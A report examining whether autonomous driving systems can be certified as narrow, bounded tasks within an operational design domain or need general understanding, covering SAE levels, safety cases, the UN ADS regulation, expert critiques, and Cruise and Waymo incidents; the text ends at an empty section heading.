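# Narrow versus general capability in the safety assessment of autonomous driving systems

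## Driving automation and what "narrow" and "general" mean

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the driving of a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. An authority that assesses a driving system normally treats it as a machine for one task, under conditions the maker has stated, and asks whether it does that task safely enough. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about whether driving is self-contained enough to be treated this way. This question matters more now that some developers build driving systems from models first trained to read, describe pictures and answer questions.

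### Who does what at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that SAE International, an engineers' association, wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. It sorts driving automation into six levels by how a person and a system divide the work of driving. This work consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens in them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

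| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Acting when the system fails or reaches its limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car with emergency braking only |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | System | System | A person in the driver's seat, on request | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
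| 4 | System | System | System | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive | None in service |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for a whole journey, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, and only systems at these levels are called automated driving systems (ADS).

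At Level 3 the person may look away from the road but must stay ready to take over. If a system built for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot get past, it issues what SAE International calls a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the wreck. A Level 4 system has to manage without that help. A robotaxi that develops a fault in a city might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and call for assistance. This stable, stopped state is called a minimal risk condition, and the people inside remain passengers throughout. Safe Self Drive's *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026), an unsigned consumer guide and so a weak source, describes Level 3 as stalling among private buyers while Level 4 robotaxis spread through large cities.

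The levels describe the roles that a design gives to the driver and the system, rather than ranking systems by skill. The manufacturer chooses the level when it designs the system, and SAE International notes that nobody can determine it by observing the car. Tesla's Level 2 system works on city streets and motorways, while Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, works only on certain motorways. A driver who neglects the assigned role still holds it, and the levels do not address legal liability.

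### The operational design domain

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include places, road types, speeds, weather, traffic and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 5 systems have no ODD.

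For a robotaxi, an ODD might read as follows (the case is invented):

> The system is designed to operate at all hours on public streets with speed limits up to 40 mph inside a mapped area of one city, excluding motorways and unpaved roads. It can operate in dry weather or moderate rain, with visibility of at least 100 metres and no snow, ice or standing water.

In a car without a driver, the system has to detect when these conditions stop holding, which can happen within a minute if fog closes in. SAE International allows for brief departures. For example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines may cross a short stretch of worn paint by following its map and the car ahead. If the paint stays missing, the system must ask for help or stop. The written ODD may therefore differ from the one the system applies in practice, which depends on what the car can detect.

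With machine learning, the two can diverge. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that many of a learned system's assumptions about its surroundings are implicit in its training data and have not been written down. One remedy they describe is out-of-distribution detection, in which software compares sensor data from the road with the training data and flags mismatches.

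The invented ODD above also leaves out many events that could happen within it, such as a child running after a ball, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a van. An ODD limits the setting but does not list what other people will do there, and much of the dispute over whether driving is a bounded task is about how much that omission matters.

### Safety cases and approval

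A maker who claims that a system is safe within its ODD commonly supports the claim with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to bring to market. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For the robotaxi above, the top claim might be that within its ODD it drives at least as safely as a competent and careful person. Narrower claims would support this one, for instance that the robotaxi brakes in time for pedestrians at night and that it stops safely when fog arrives. The evidence would come from simulations, track tests and road trials. In the arguments, the maker would have to explain, among other things, why simulator results should hold on a real street.

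A reviewer can challenge a safety case at any of these points. A safety case also covers only the use and conditions it names, so a sound case for a car in one city in moderate rain does not show that the same car is safe in snow. Regulators have nonetheless come to prefer safety cases to fixed tests. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft of the UN regulation that governments voted through in June 2026 relies more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests.

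Who reads the safety case, and when, depends on the country. Under type approval, an authority examines and approves a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the European Union, Japan and South Korea among those that use type approval, and they recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 UN agreement.

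The United States uses self-certification. *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, explains that manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency approves nothing beforehand. This spares manufacturers the cost and delay of government testing before sale, but NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

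A manufacturer can certify compliance only with standards that exist, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for ADSs was in force. An American robotaxi company therefore certifies its cars' brakes and lamps under federal law, but no federal standard covers how well the cars drive. Some states, including California, require their own permits.

Rules for drivers and rules for vehicles both developed on the assumption that a person would be driving. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) observes that governments developed the two sets of rules separately and that an automated vehicle fits neither. A driving test can take less than an hour because the examiner assumes that the candidate has already had years of practice at reading faces, guessing intentions and telling a plastic bag from a rock. An assessor of an automated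 driving system has to decide which of these abilities driving requires and whether the system has them.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People on every side of this debate call driving systems "narrow", but they do not all mean the same thing. This report uses its own, nonstandard division of the term into three senses.

A system is narrow in output if it can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, whatever its model has learned. An engineer can check this by tracing where the model's outputs go. The result depends on the whole installation as well as the model. If the same model answers passengers' questions through a cabin speaker or sends messages over the car's data link, the system is no longer narrow in output.

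A system is narrow in conditions if it is permitted to operate only inside its operational design domain (ODD). The evidence for this is the permission itself and whatever mechanism keeps the car inside the ODD. A Level 5 vehicle would not be narrow in this sense, though it could still be narrow in output.

Narrowness in capability is a property of the model alone. A model is narrow in this sense if it lacks skills outside driving, even when someone tries to elicit them. Establishing this requires examining the model, because a wiring diagram, an ODD and an SAE level all describe only what the vehicle does on the road. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has learned from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. Examples include large language models and vision-language models (which take in pictures as well as text).

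For a long time, a driving system that was narrow in one of the three senses was narrow in all of them, so one word was enough. The car with which a Carnegie Mellon team won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, an American contest for driverless vehicles, is a fair example of a hand-engineered driving stack. In these stacks, separate modules find objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the wheels, and engineers write most of the rules that connect them. The car could only drive, it did so on a prepared course, and its software had no other skills. Later stacks of this kind are less strictly narrow. Ullrich and colleagues describe how developers often start individual modules from pretrained networks, known as backbones, and then train them further for the job. A backbone that learned to recognise everyday images has slightly broader abilities than driving requires, but it is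 still far from being able to hold a conversation.

An end-to-end network replaces the chain of modules with a single model that turns sensor data into a planned path. If it was trained only on driving data, it is normally narrow in all three senses too, but the evidence for this is weaker. An engineer can read hand-written rules to see what the software does, but has to infer that a network lacks other skills from the fact that nothing in its training data would have taught them. This is a good inference for chemistry or computer hacking. It is less clear what the network has learned about human behaviour, since driving data contain a great deal of it.

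A driving system built on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and text and outputs actions, can be narrow in some senses but not others. Developers usually make a VLA by fine-tuning (further training) a pretrained vision-language model. They can connect its outputs to the steering and brakes alone, and an authority can restrict the car to a few districts of one city. The system is then narrow in output and in conditions. But the model may still retain much of what it learned in pretraining, in which case it is not narrow in capability.

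Fine-tuning makes this harder to judge. It changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Ullrich and colleagues conclude that this makes earlier validation of the pretrained model obsolete. A developer therefore cannot rely on the pretrained model's clean safety record. By the same reasoning, an assessor has to check which of the pretrained model's skills the fine-tuned model still has.

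Much confusion comes from switching between these senses. "It only drives" is a reasonable description of a VLA in a robotaxi if it refers to the controls the model can reach, but it might be false as a description of the model itself. Likewise, a small ODD doesn't support claims about what the model could do if somebody copied it out of the car.

### Two meanings of "takeover"

"Takeover" has two established meanings in this field. Driver takeover means that a person resumes driving from the system, on request or by choice. This happens every day, and the concern is that the person will be too slow or inattentive to do it well. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over people or institutions against human wishes. It has not happened, and researchers disagree about how likely it is. The rest of this report uses both terms in full.

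Driver takeover and AI takeover also depend on different kinds of narrowness. A Level 3 system needs driver takeover because it is narrow in the conditions it can handle and will eventually meet ones it can't. How far a driving system could contribute to AI takeover depends on what its model can do and what its outputs can affect.

The debate has four main positions. Supporters of bounded certification hold that driving is a definable task, and that an authority can approve a system by specifying the driving conditions and requiring evidence that the system drives safely in them. Their critics reply that drivers keep meeting situations nobody listed, so safe driving draws on a general understanding of people and things. Developers who work with general-purpose models argue that fine-tuning one is the practical way to build that understanding into a car. A fourth group, more concerned with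 AI takeover than with collisions, holds that a system that can only drive adds little to the risk of takeover.

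## The case for certifying driving as a bounded task

Supporters of bounded certification start from the engineering definition of safety, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, gives as preventing a system from affecting its environment in a harmful way. By this definition, nobody can say whether software is safe without knowing what it controls and where. An inspector who certifies a lift asks how many people it carries, how it could injure them and what prevents that, and does not need to measure the controller's intelligence. Supporters think certifiers should ask the same questions about a driving system, although it can injure people in many more ways.

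Safety in this sense also differs from doing the job well. Khlaaf complains that AI developers often treat a system as safe once it does what people intended, and contrasts two requirements for a driving system to show the mistake. The functional requirement is that the system must get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A system could do this every time and still force a motorcyclist off the road. The safety requirement is that the system must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s².

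A more intelligent model might choose lanes better, but an assessor would still have to check separately how its lane changes affect other road users. The assessor can measure those effects against the 2 m/s² limit, and a high score on a general reasoning test would not replace that measurement.

### One hazard, from the ODD to the road

The method has six steps. The maker states the ODD, finds hazards, derives safety requirements, collects evidence, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitors the system in service. The example below applies all six to Khlaaf's lane-crossing requirement, using the invented robotaxi described earlier. The 2 m/s² limit is Khlaaf's, and the other numbers are illustrative.

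The robotaxi's ODD allows streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, moderate rain and visibility down to 100 metres. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives makers a common way to write an ODD. It groups conditions under scenery (such as road layout), environment (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). An assessor can then compare the conditions tested with those claimed.

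With the ODD settled, engineers look for hazards, which Khlaaf defines as conditions that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a hazard is with how bad its result would be. One hazard is the robotaxi moving into the next lane just ahead of a faster car. Two standards guide the search for causes. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a rear radar losing power. ISO 21448 deals with cases where every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as when spray from a wet road hides an approaching car from a working camera. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain in *Closing the gaps* that ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse and uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances that expose a weakness.

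Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove. Engineers therefore can't work out how often the robotaxi will pull out unsafely by adding up the failure rates of its parts, and have to ask what the software will do in particular circumstances.

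This is where the safety requirement comes in. Braking at 2 m/s² is noticeable but comfortable, and an emergency stop on a dry road is about four times as hard. To apply the limit, the robotaxi needs to know how large a gap to leave. Suppose it is travelling at 20 mph and a car is approaching in the next lane at 40 mph, so that the car closes on it at 8.9 metres per second. The other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes at exactly 2 m/s² and ends up 5 metres behind. The gap the robotaxi needs is:

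> closing speed × reaction time + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × 2 m/s²) + 5 m
>
> = 13.4 m + 20.0 m + 5 m, or about 38 metres

The calculation leads to further requirements. If the robotaxi underestimates the other car's speed by 2 metres per second, it actually needs a gap of 51 metres, so engineers must also set a limit on speed estimation errors. The ODD may also have to change. A robotaxi creeping out from the kerb is almost stationary, so a car approaching at 40 mph would require a gap of about 112 metres, which is more than the 100 metres of visibility in the ODD. The maker could require clearer air on 40 mph streets or make the robotaxi accelerate harder as it pulls out.

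The requirement protects only people travelling at legal speeds. A driver doing 55 mph who met the same 38-metre gap would have to brake at more than 8 m/s² to avoid contact, which is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road and usually beyond it in rain. Since speeding is common, a careful hazard analysis would add a requirement to cover it. Supporters would count it in the method's favour that a reviewer can find this omission by reading one sentence and doing some arithmetic.

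The maker might collect evidence by simulating many thousands of lane changes with different speeds, gaps, vehicles and weather. It could repeat a sample of them on a test track to check the simulator, then use road trials to see how drivers behind the robotaxi react. The maker also needs separate evidence for the network that detects approaching vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the older vehicle standards to components that use AI and covers how their training and test data are chosen and checked.

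Such evidence is less complete for a learned component than for ordinary software. Khlaaf notes that established techniques such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) do not carry over to machine-learning models. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor can still observe whether the robotaxi leaves 38 metres, but has less basis for predicting what it will do in an untested case.

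The maker then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, covers this step. It calls for a safety case and lists many topics the case should address, but sets no pass mark for driving. For the lane change, the maker might claim that the robotaxi will break the 2 m/s² limit no more often than a careful driver would, and support that claim with results from the simulations, track tests and trials.

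The hardest part is still deciding how often a hazard may occur. Burton and McDermid note that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for unknown triggering conditions. Khlaaf calls determining the probability of failure in AI-based systems an open problem and leaves the likelihood of hazards outside the paper's scope. The method therefore organises the judgement about acceptable risk, but the maker and the authority still have to make it.

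Once the robotaxi is in service, the maker checks whether the argument holds. The car can record each lane change and estimate how hard the driver behind had to brake, and engineers can investigate every case above 2 m/s² as a warning before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested similar warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. However, the recordings come from an American study of human drivers, and an automated system might get into dangerous situations that these measures miss.

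### Why the stated use comes first

All six steps depend on the ODD. Khlaaf uses this point to argue against assessing general-purpose models such as GPT-3 in the abstract. People can apply such a model to law, advertising, medicine and many other fields, each with its own hazards. Assessing the model in general would require considering every application, which Khlaaf calls intractable. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and have no standard procedure for certifying a generic vehicle.

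Khlaaf's remedy is to extend the ODD from driving to other AI systems. The extended version would specify the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which the model receives information and acts, the assets at stake, and any groups the system might harm disproportionately. A developer who wanted to offer one model for several applications would need a risk assessment for each.

Applied to cars, this argument supports bounded certification. Assessors can evaluate a model once a maker installs it in a robotaxi and states where the robotaxi will drive, even if nobody could assess the model in the abstract. Unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry, do not affect the 38-metre gap. This conclusion holds only if the model is used solely for driving. If it also talks to passengers, those conversations are a separate application and need their own assessment.

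In a white paper from the University of York and Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, Burton and McDermid limit their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, which they call "Narrow AI". They exclude end-to-end learning and artificial general intelligence because both would raise many issues that need more research and public debate. They also say that systems able to adapt their own goals should not do safety-related work in open, changing surroundings.

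Their "Narrow AI" is narrower than any of the three senses used here. Even an end-to-end network that is narrow in all three senses falls outside their limits, because it performs the whole driving task. This may affect what engineers can test in the lane change. In a modular system, they can set a requirement for the module that estimates the approaching car's speed and test that module separately. An end-to-end network may never produce such an estimate, so they may be able to test only the final manoeuvre.

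The white paper thus supports certifying a modular system within an ODD well, but it gives much less support for certifying a car that runs on one large network, even if that network can only drive.

### What the UN regulation requires for first approval

Governments have now built much of this method into international vehicle rules. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose participants include the United States, China and Japan, backed two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026) record a consensus vote for the global regulation on 24 June, with twelve parties in favour and three abstaining.

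The scope is wide. Inside Global Tech gives it as Level 3 and above, and GlobalAutoRegs lists passenger cars, buses and goods vehicles among the categories that Regulation No. 185 covers. A maker seeking a first approval has to satisfy the authority on the following points:

- **Safety management.** The maker needs a system of procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that auditors must examine it.
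- **Tests.** UNECE's summary of the global text calls for virtual, track and real-world testing. The maker also has to show that the tests are credible, for instance by comparing simulator results with results from the track.
- **Safety case.** The maker has to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task within its ODD. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's account, specifies normal traffic, critical situations and failures.
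- **Monitoring.** The maker has to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, so it needs these arrangements in place when it applies. (Rules on changes after approval are a separate matter.)

Sidley notes that the authority may require audits, demonstrations or further tests rather than accept the documents as they stand. For the lane change, it could ask to see the 38-metre calculation, choose several simulated cases and have the maker repeat them on a track.

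The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but makers have considerable freedom in applying this standard. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this driver as a general, technology-neutral comparison. Makers must explain how they arrive at the comparison and allow for national differences, and they may combine several approaches. One maker might measure how much braking careful drivers impose on others when they change lanes, while another might build a mathematical model of an attentive driver. The two could reasonably reach different limits, and an authority would have to decide whether both were strict enough.

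Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 also have no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement, according to a British paper of September 2026, again as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's working group plans a second phase, in which it can correct such problems.

Press reports give different dates for when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. In July 2026, electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month away. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted the secretary of UNECE's working party, who expected January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, supports the later date. The regulation becomes law six months after the notice unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. It should enter into force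 around 30 January 2027 and legally remains a draft until then, despite the June vote.

### Whether the regulation asks about generality

The published outlines of the two texts include no test of what a driving model can do outside driving. The full texts could still contain a relevant clause, and the drafters did discuss AI. In December 2025, CLEPA and OICA, the associations of European parts suppliers and of the world's carmakers, submitted *ADS* (2025), a paper on clarifying a "statement on use of artificial intelligence" in the draft global regulation. But the requirements described above concern the vehicle's driving and the maker's organisation, so a hand-engineered stack and a fine-tuned vision-language model would have to meet the same ones.

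Governments eventually chose this neutral approach, which Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, had told UNECE's working party in 2022 that it preferred narrow AI. When the carmakers asked why, it said this was a conservative position, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The carmakers and suppliers instead argued in CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing vehicle rules remained effective for AI as vehicles then used it.

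Technology-neutral rules let an authority approve a new design without first rewriting the regulation. They can also miss problems specific to one technology, and some governments already suspect that this has happened. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the working group examine end-to-end systems and consider specific requirements for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan is concerned that assessors have limited insight into how these systems reach decisions, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Similar difficulties led Burton and McDermid to treat end-to-end learning with caution. Like the regulation's main requirements, Japan's concerns relate to how well an assessor can examine the driving, and the summary does not mention skills the model might have beyond driving.

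### Events that nobody listed

One objection to the method's first step is that an ODD written in words will never list everything that happens on a road. The drafters of the UN texts met a version of this problem in May 2026, when an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to UNECE's report of the meeting, the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a driving system would have to respond to insects if the definition included animals, and the group postponed the question to its next session. If the definition of a road user is this hard to settle, nobody can write a complete list of what road users might do.

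Supporters can reply that the method doesn't need a complete list. The lane-crossing requirement concerns the effect on another road user, so it protects the rider of a mobility scooter or a home-made tricycle even if no engineer thought of either. ISO 21448 likewise assumes that some triggering conditions are unknown at the start. Engineers search for these conditions and change the design or restrict the ODD when they find one. They then argue that the conditions still undiscovered are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

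Another reply is to separate two sources of uncertainty. The first is the open context, meaning that roads produce situations nobody has specified. A mattress falling from a van is difficult for a human driver, a hand-written program and a neural network. The second is the use of AI. A network might fail to notice an ordinary car in low sunlight, even though the maker specified and tested for both the car and the sunlight.

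Burton and McDermid's categories support this distinction, though they do not match it exactly. Their "specification uncertainty" includes doubt about whether engineers have completely described the ODD and acceptable behaviour. Their "technical uncertainty" concerns how predictably the components perform, including sensors that work less well in bad weather and actuators whose performance varies, as well as machine learning.

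The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A maker can deal with the mattress by collecting reports of road debris and deciding how the car should behave when something blocks its lane. It can deal with the missed car by gathering more images in low sun, adding a radar or installing a runtime monitor that checks the network's outputs. The ODD would still be incomplete if the maker replaced its network with hand-written rules, so supporters can say that this incompleteness is no argument against learned systems in particular and no reason to start measuring their intelligence.

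This reply works up to a point, but the cases that worry critics most involve both uncertainties. Burton and McDermid give a system's unpredictable reaction to previously unseen events as an example of technical uncertainty. The falling mattress is a situation nobody specified, and a network may react to it in ways nobody can foresee. Burton and McDermid also expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system of this kind, and they warn that arguments about how rarely these will cause harm are very uncertain.

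They answer that engineers must build resilient systems, which can absorb events nobody foresaw. Caution provides some resilience, since a robotaxi can slow down for any object it does not recognise and reach a minimal risk condition if the road stays blocked. But the car must also recognise situations where stopping is a poor response, such as on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Burton and McDermid attribute part of the difficulty to transferring decisions from people to systems that do not understand the context as a person does. Bounded certification can work if cautious rules and a well-chosen ODD compensate for that lack of understanding, but its critics doubt that they can.

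## The case that safe driving needs general capability

Critics of bounded certification accept that an authority can restrict where a car drives and what its software controls. They doubt that a model with no understanding of anything outside driving can be safe even within those restrictions. Set out as premises, their argument runs:

1. Roads produce an open-ended set of situations.
2. Drivers can handle some of these only by reasoning about people, their intentions and unfamiliar objects.
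3. Tests can't sample every situation, so a car may pass them all and still fail on the road.
4. People get through situations they never practised by using a general understanding of the world, most of which they acquired outside a car.

The critics conclude that a safe driver needs general understanding, and that a test of driving skill alone will miss it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that machines need general abilities to drive because people use them. Human chess players also rely on general abilities, yet chess programs beat them without having any. Defenders of the argument can reply that chess has a fixed board and a complete list of legal moves, while a street has neither. The strength of this reply depends on what "general understanding" means. It could mean the everyday judgement of a teenager or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine's ability to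 do almost any intellectual task a person can. The people whose work supports the argument differ on this, and some accept the conclusion about tests without believing that a car needs AGI.

### What a driving test takes for granted

In 2024 Henry Liu, an engineering professor, called on the federal government to give automated vehicles a driver's test. He expected them to be widely deployed on American roads within five to ten years and saw this as a reason for the government to act (Fortune, 2024).

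Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had been arguing against such proposals since 2016. He points out that applicants for an American licence must pass a test and also be old enough, usually 16, so a 12-year-old who drives brilliantly still doesn't get one. Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)*, treats age as a rough stand-in for abilities that no examiner checks, such as coping with ambiguity, reasoning about consequences, growing more cautious when a situation becomes unpredictable, and finding something reasonable to do when it goes wrong.

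One of his examples is a truck that has broken down on a two-lane road. A driver behind it must either cross a double yellow line to go round or wait, possibly for hours. Most 16-year-olds can work out that they should check for oncoming traffic and go round.

Passing the test doesn't show that a machine could do the same. Koopman thinks machine learning is especially poor at recognizing situations it can't handle. He told Forbes in 2025 that it "has no common sense; it has false confidence" (reproduced by ExpertFile). He grants that automated cars won't drive drunk or distracted, but he doesn't think avoiding stupid mistakes amounts to mature judgement.

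Koopman asks for better engineering evidence and never for a car with general intelligence. He suggests treating a rigorous design process as the machine's equivalent of "being 16", and using road tests to confirm that the process worked. This puts him closer to the supporters of bounded certification than his comparison with teenagers suggests. His objection is strong against a test like Liu's but much weaker against a safety case, which includes evidence about design. A safety case would still have to address judgement, though, and Koopman says that nobody is sure how to establish that a car has as much judgement as a 16-year-old.

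### Guesses and judgement

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that driving networks and language models work on the same principle. Both guess what comes next, whether a steering input or a word, but she argued that they can't assess whether the guess is good enough for the circumstances. "Probabilistic estimates do not approximate judgment under uncertainty," she wrote.

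Her main example is a crash in June 2022 involving a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi began a left turn between two other cars, on a feasible path. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn, and the robotaxi braked to a stop in the middle of the intersection. The Prius was going too fast to turn, so it continued straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both cars.

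A person would probably have seen that the Prius couldn't turn, but a few lines of code could also have detected this. Suppose the car was doing 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, and the corner had a radius of 10 metres. Turning would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s² (the speed squared divided by the radius), which is more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. An engineer could program the software to reject any prediction that exceeds the tyres' limit, without giving it general understanding.

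The crash is therefore weak evidence that driving networks need general understanding, and better evidence that engineers fail to think of every check in advance. In another Cruise crash, in March 2023, the software used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where the back of an articulated bus would be. It discarded correct readings from the car's laser sensor, and the car ran into the bus. Engineers can correct that mistake too, once they have seen it.

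Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for these systems and issue permits accordingly, rather than wait for AGI. She finds the same lack of judgement in language models, so she gives no reason to expect that putting one in a car would give the car better judgement.

### Is driving "AGI-complete"?

A problem is "AGI-complete" if only a machine with AGI could solve it. People on internet forums have repeatedly asked whether driving is such a problem. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, kraemahz (2022) pointed out that people could box a car in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers in order to rob it. The post also lists physical hazards such as sinkholes and landslides. A car that only follows rules would handle these situations much worse than a person, argued kraemahz, who also asked whether matching human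 performance on every road would require AGI.

The few people who replied mostly thought AGI was unnecessary. One doubted that human drivers deal with these attacks especially well and wrote that "The solution here isn't AGI". This person thought developers should instead notice that people follow different rules from the written ones and design the car to do the same. Another said that a car only has to make decisions that people make in a few seconds, so it wouldn't need many of the abilities AGI could have.

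Even when a driver has only a few seconds to think, the right decision can depend on broad knowledge. The same commenter described a custom in Karachi, learned from an acquaintance who grew up there. If a motorcycle tries to stop alongside a driver waiting at a red light on a quiet road, the driver leaves at once, because the rider may be a mugger. The decision takes a second or two, but it depends on knowing about robbery, local habits and what the rider probably wants. A developer could program this rule, but only after hearing about it from somebody who understood why people follow it.

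The roboticist Rodney Brooks says in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 essay, that a self-driving car "does not need to have general human level intelligence", but is "certainly a lower bound on human level intelligence". Writers on this question sometimes mistakenly cite him as though he thought that driving requires AGI. He reasons that a machine with AGI could drive, because people can, so if self-driving cars are decades away, AGI must be at least as far off. This argument would hold even if driving needed only a small part of what AGI involves, and Brooks calls driving "a very low bound".

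When a reader credited Brooks with the view that the lack of AGI was holding back self-driving cars, he replied that he had not said that. He told another reader that he was "not so sure" Level 5 requires full AGI, but added that he might be too optimistic. He expected autonomous cars to arrive through changes to roads and through services confined to limited areas. None of Brooks, Koopman and Cummings claims that safe driving is AGI-complete. The argument that deserves an answer is that safe driving needs a broad understanding of people and objects, at a level below AGI.

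### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In response to media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The first reported case was in Georgia, and the school district in Austin, Texas, soon documented more. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its signals on.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this software, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the path. In the first known event,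 on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph, then continued while the bus's stop arm was still out.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they installed new software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

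The fix didn't end the problem. Waymo believed the update was sufficient, so it turned down a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district had by then counted 19 incidents. In one, the student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported totals of 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta by late January. An Austin spokesperson told Blad that violations had continued after the recall.

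On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, a recall query, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It said that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. The agency's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post and a weak source. Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

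The November update did not solve the problem, since a majority of the incidents came after it. But the incident rate could still have fallen a long way. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, whereas the agency had almost a year afterwards to collect reports, and Waymo's fleet was growing.

### Missing understanding or an ordinary defect?

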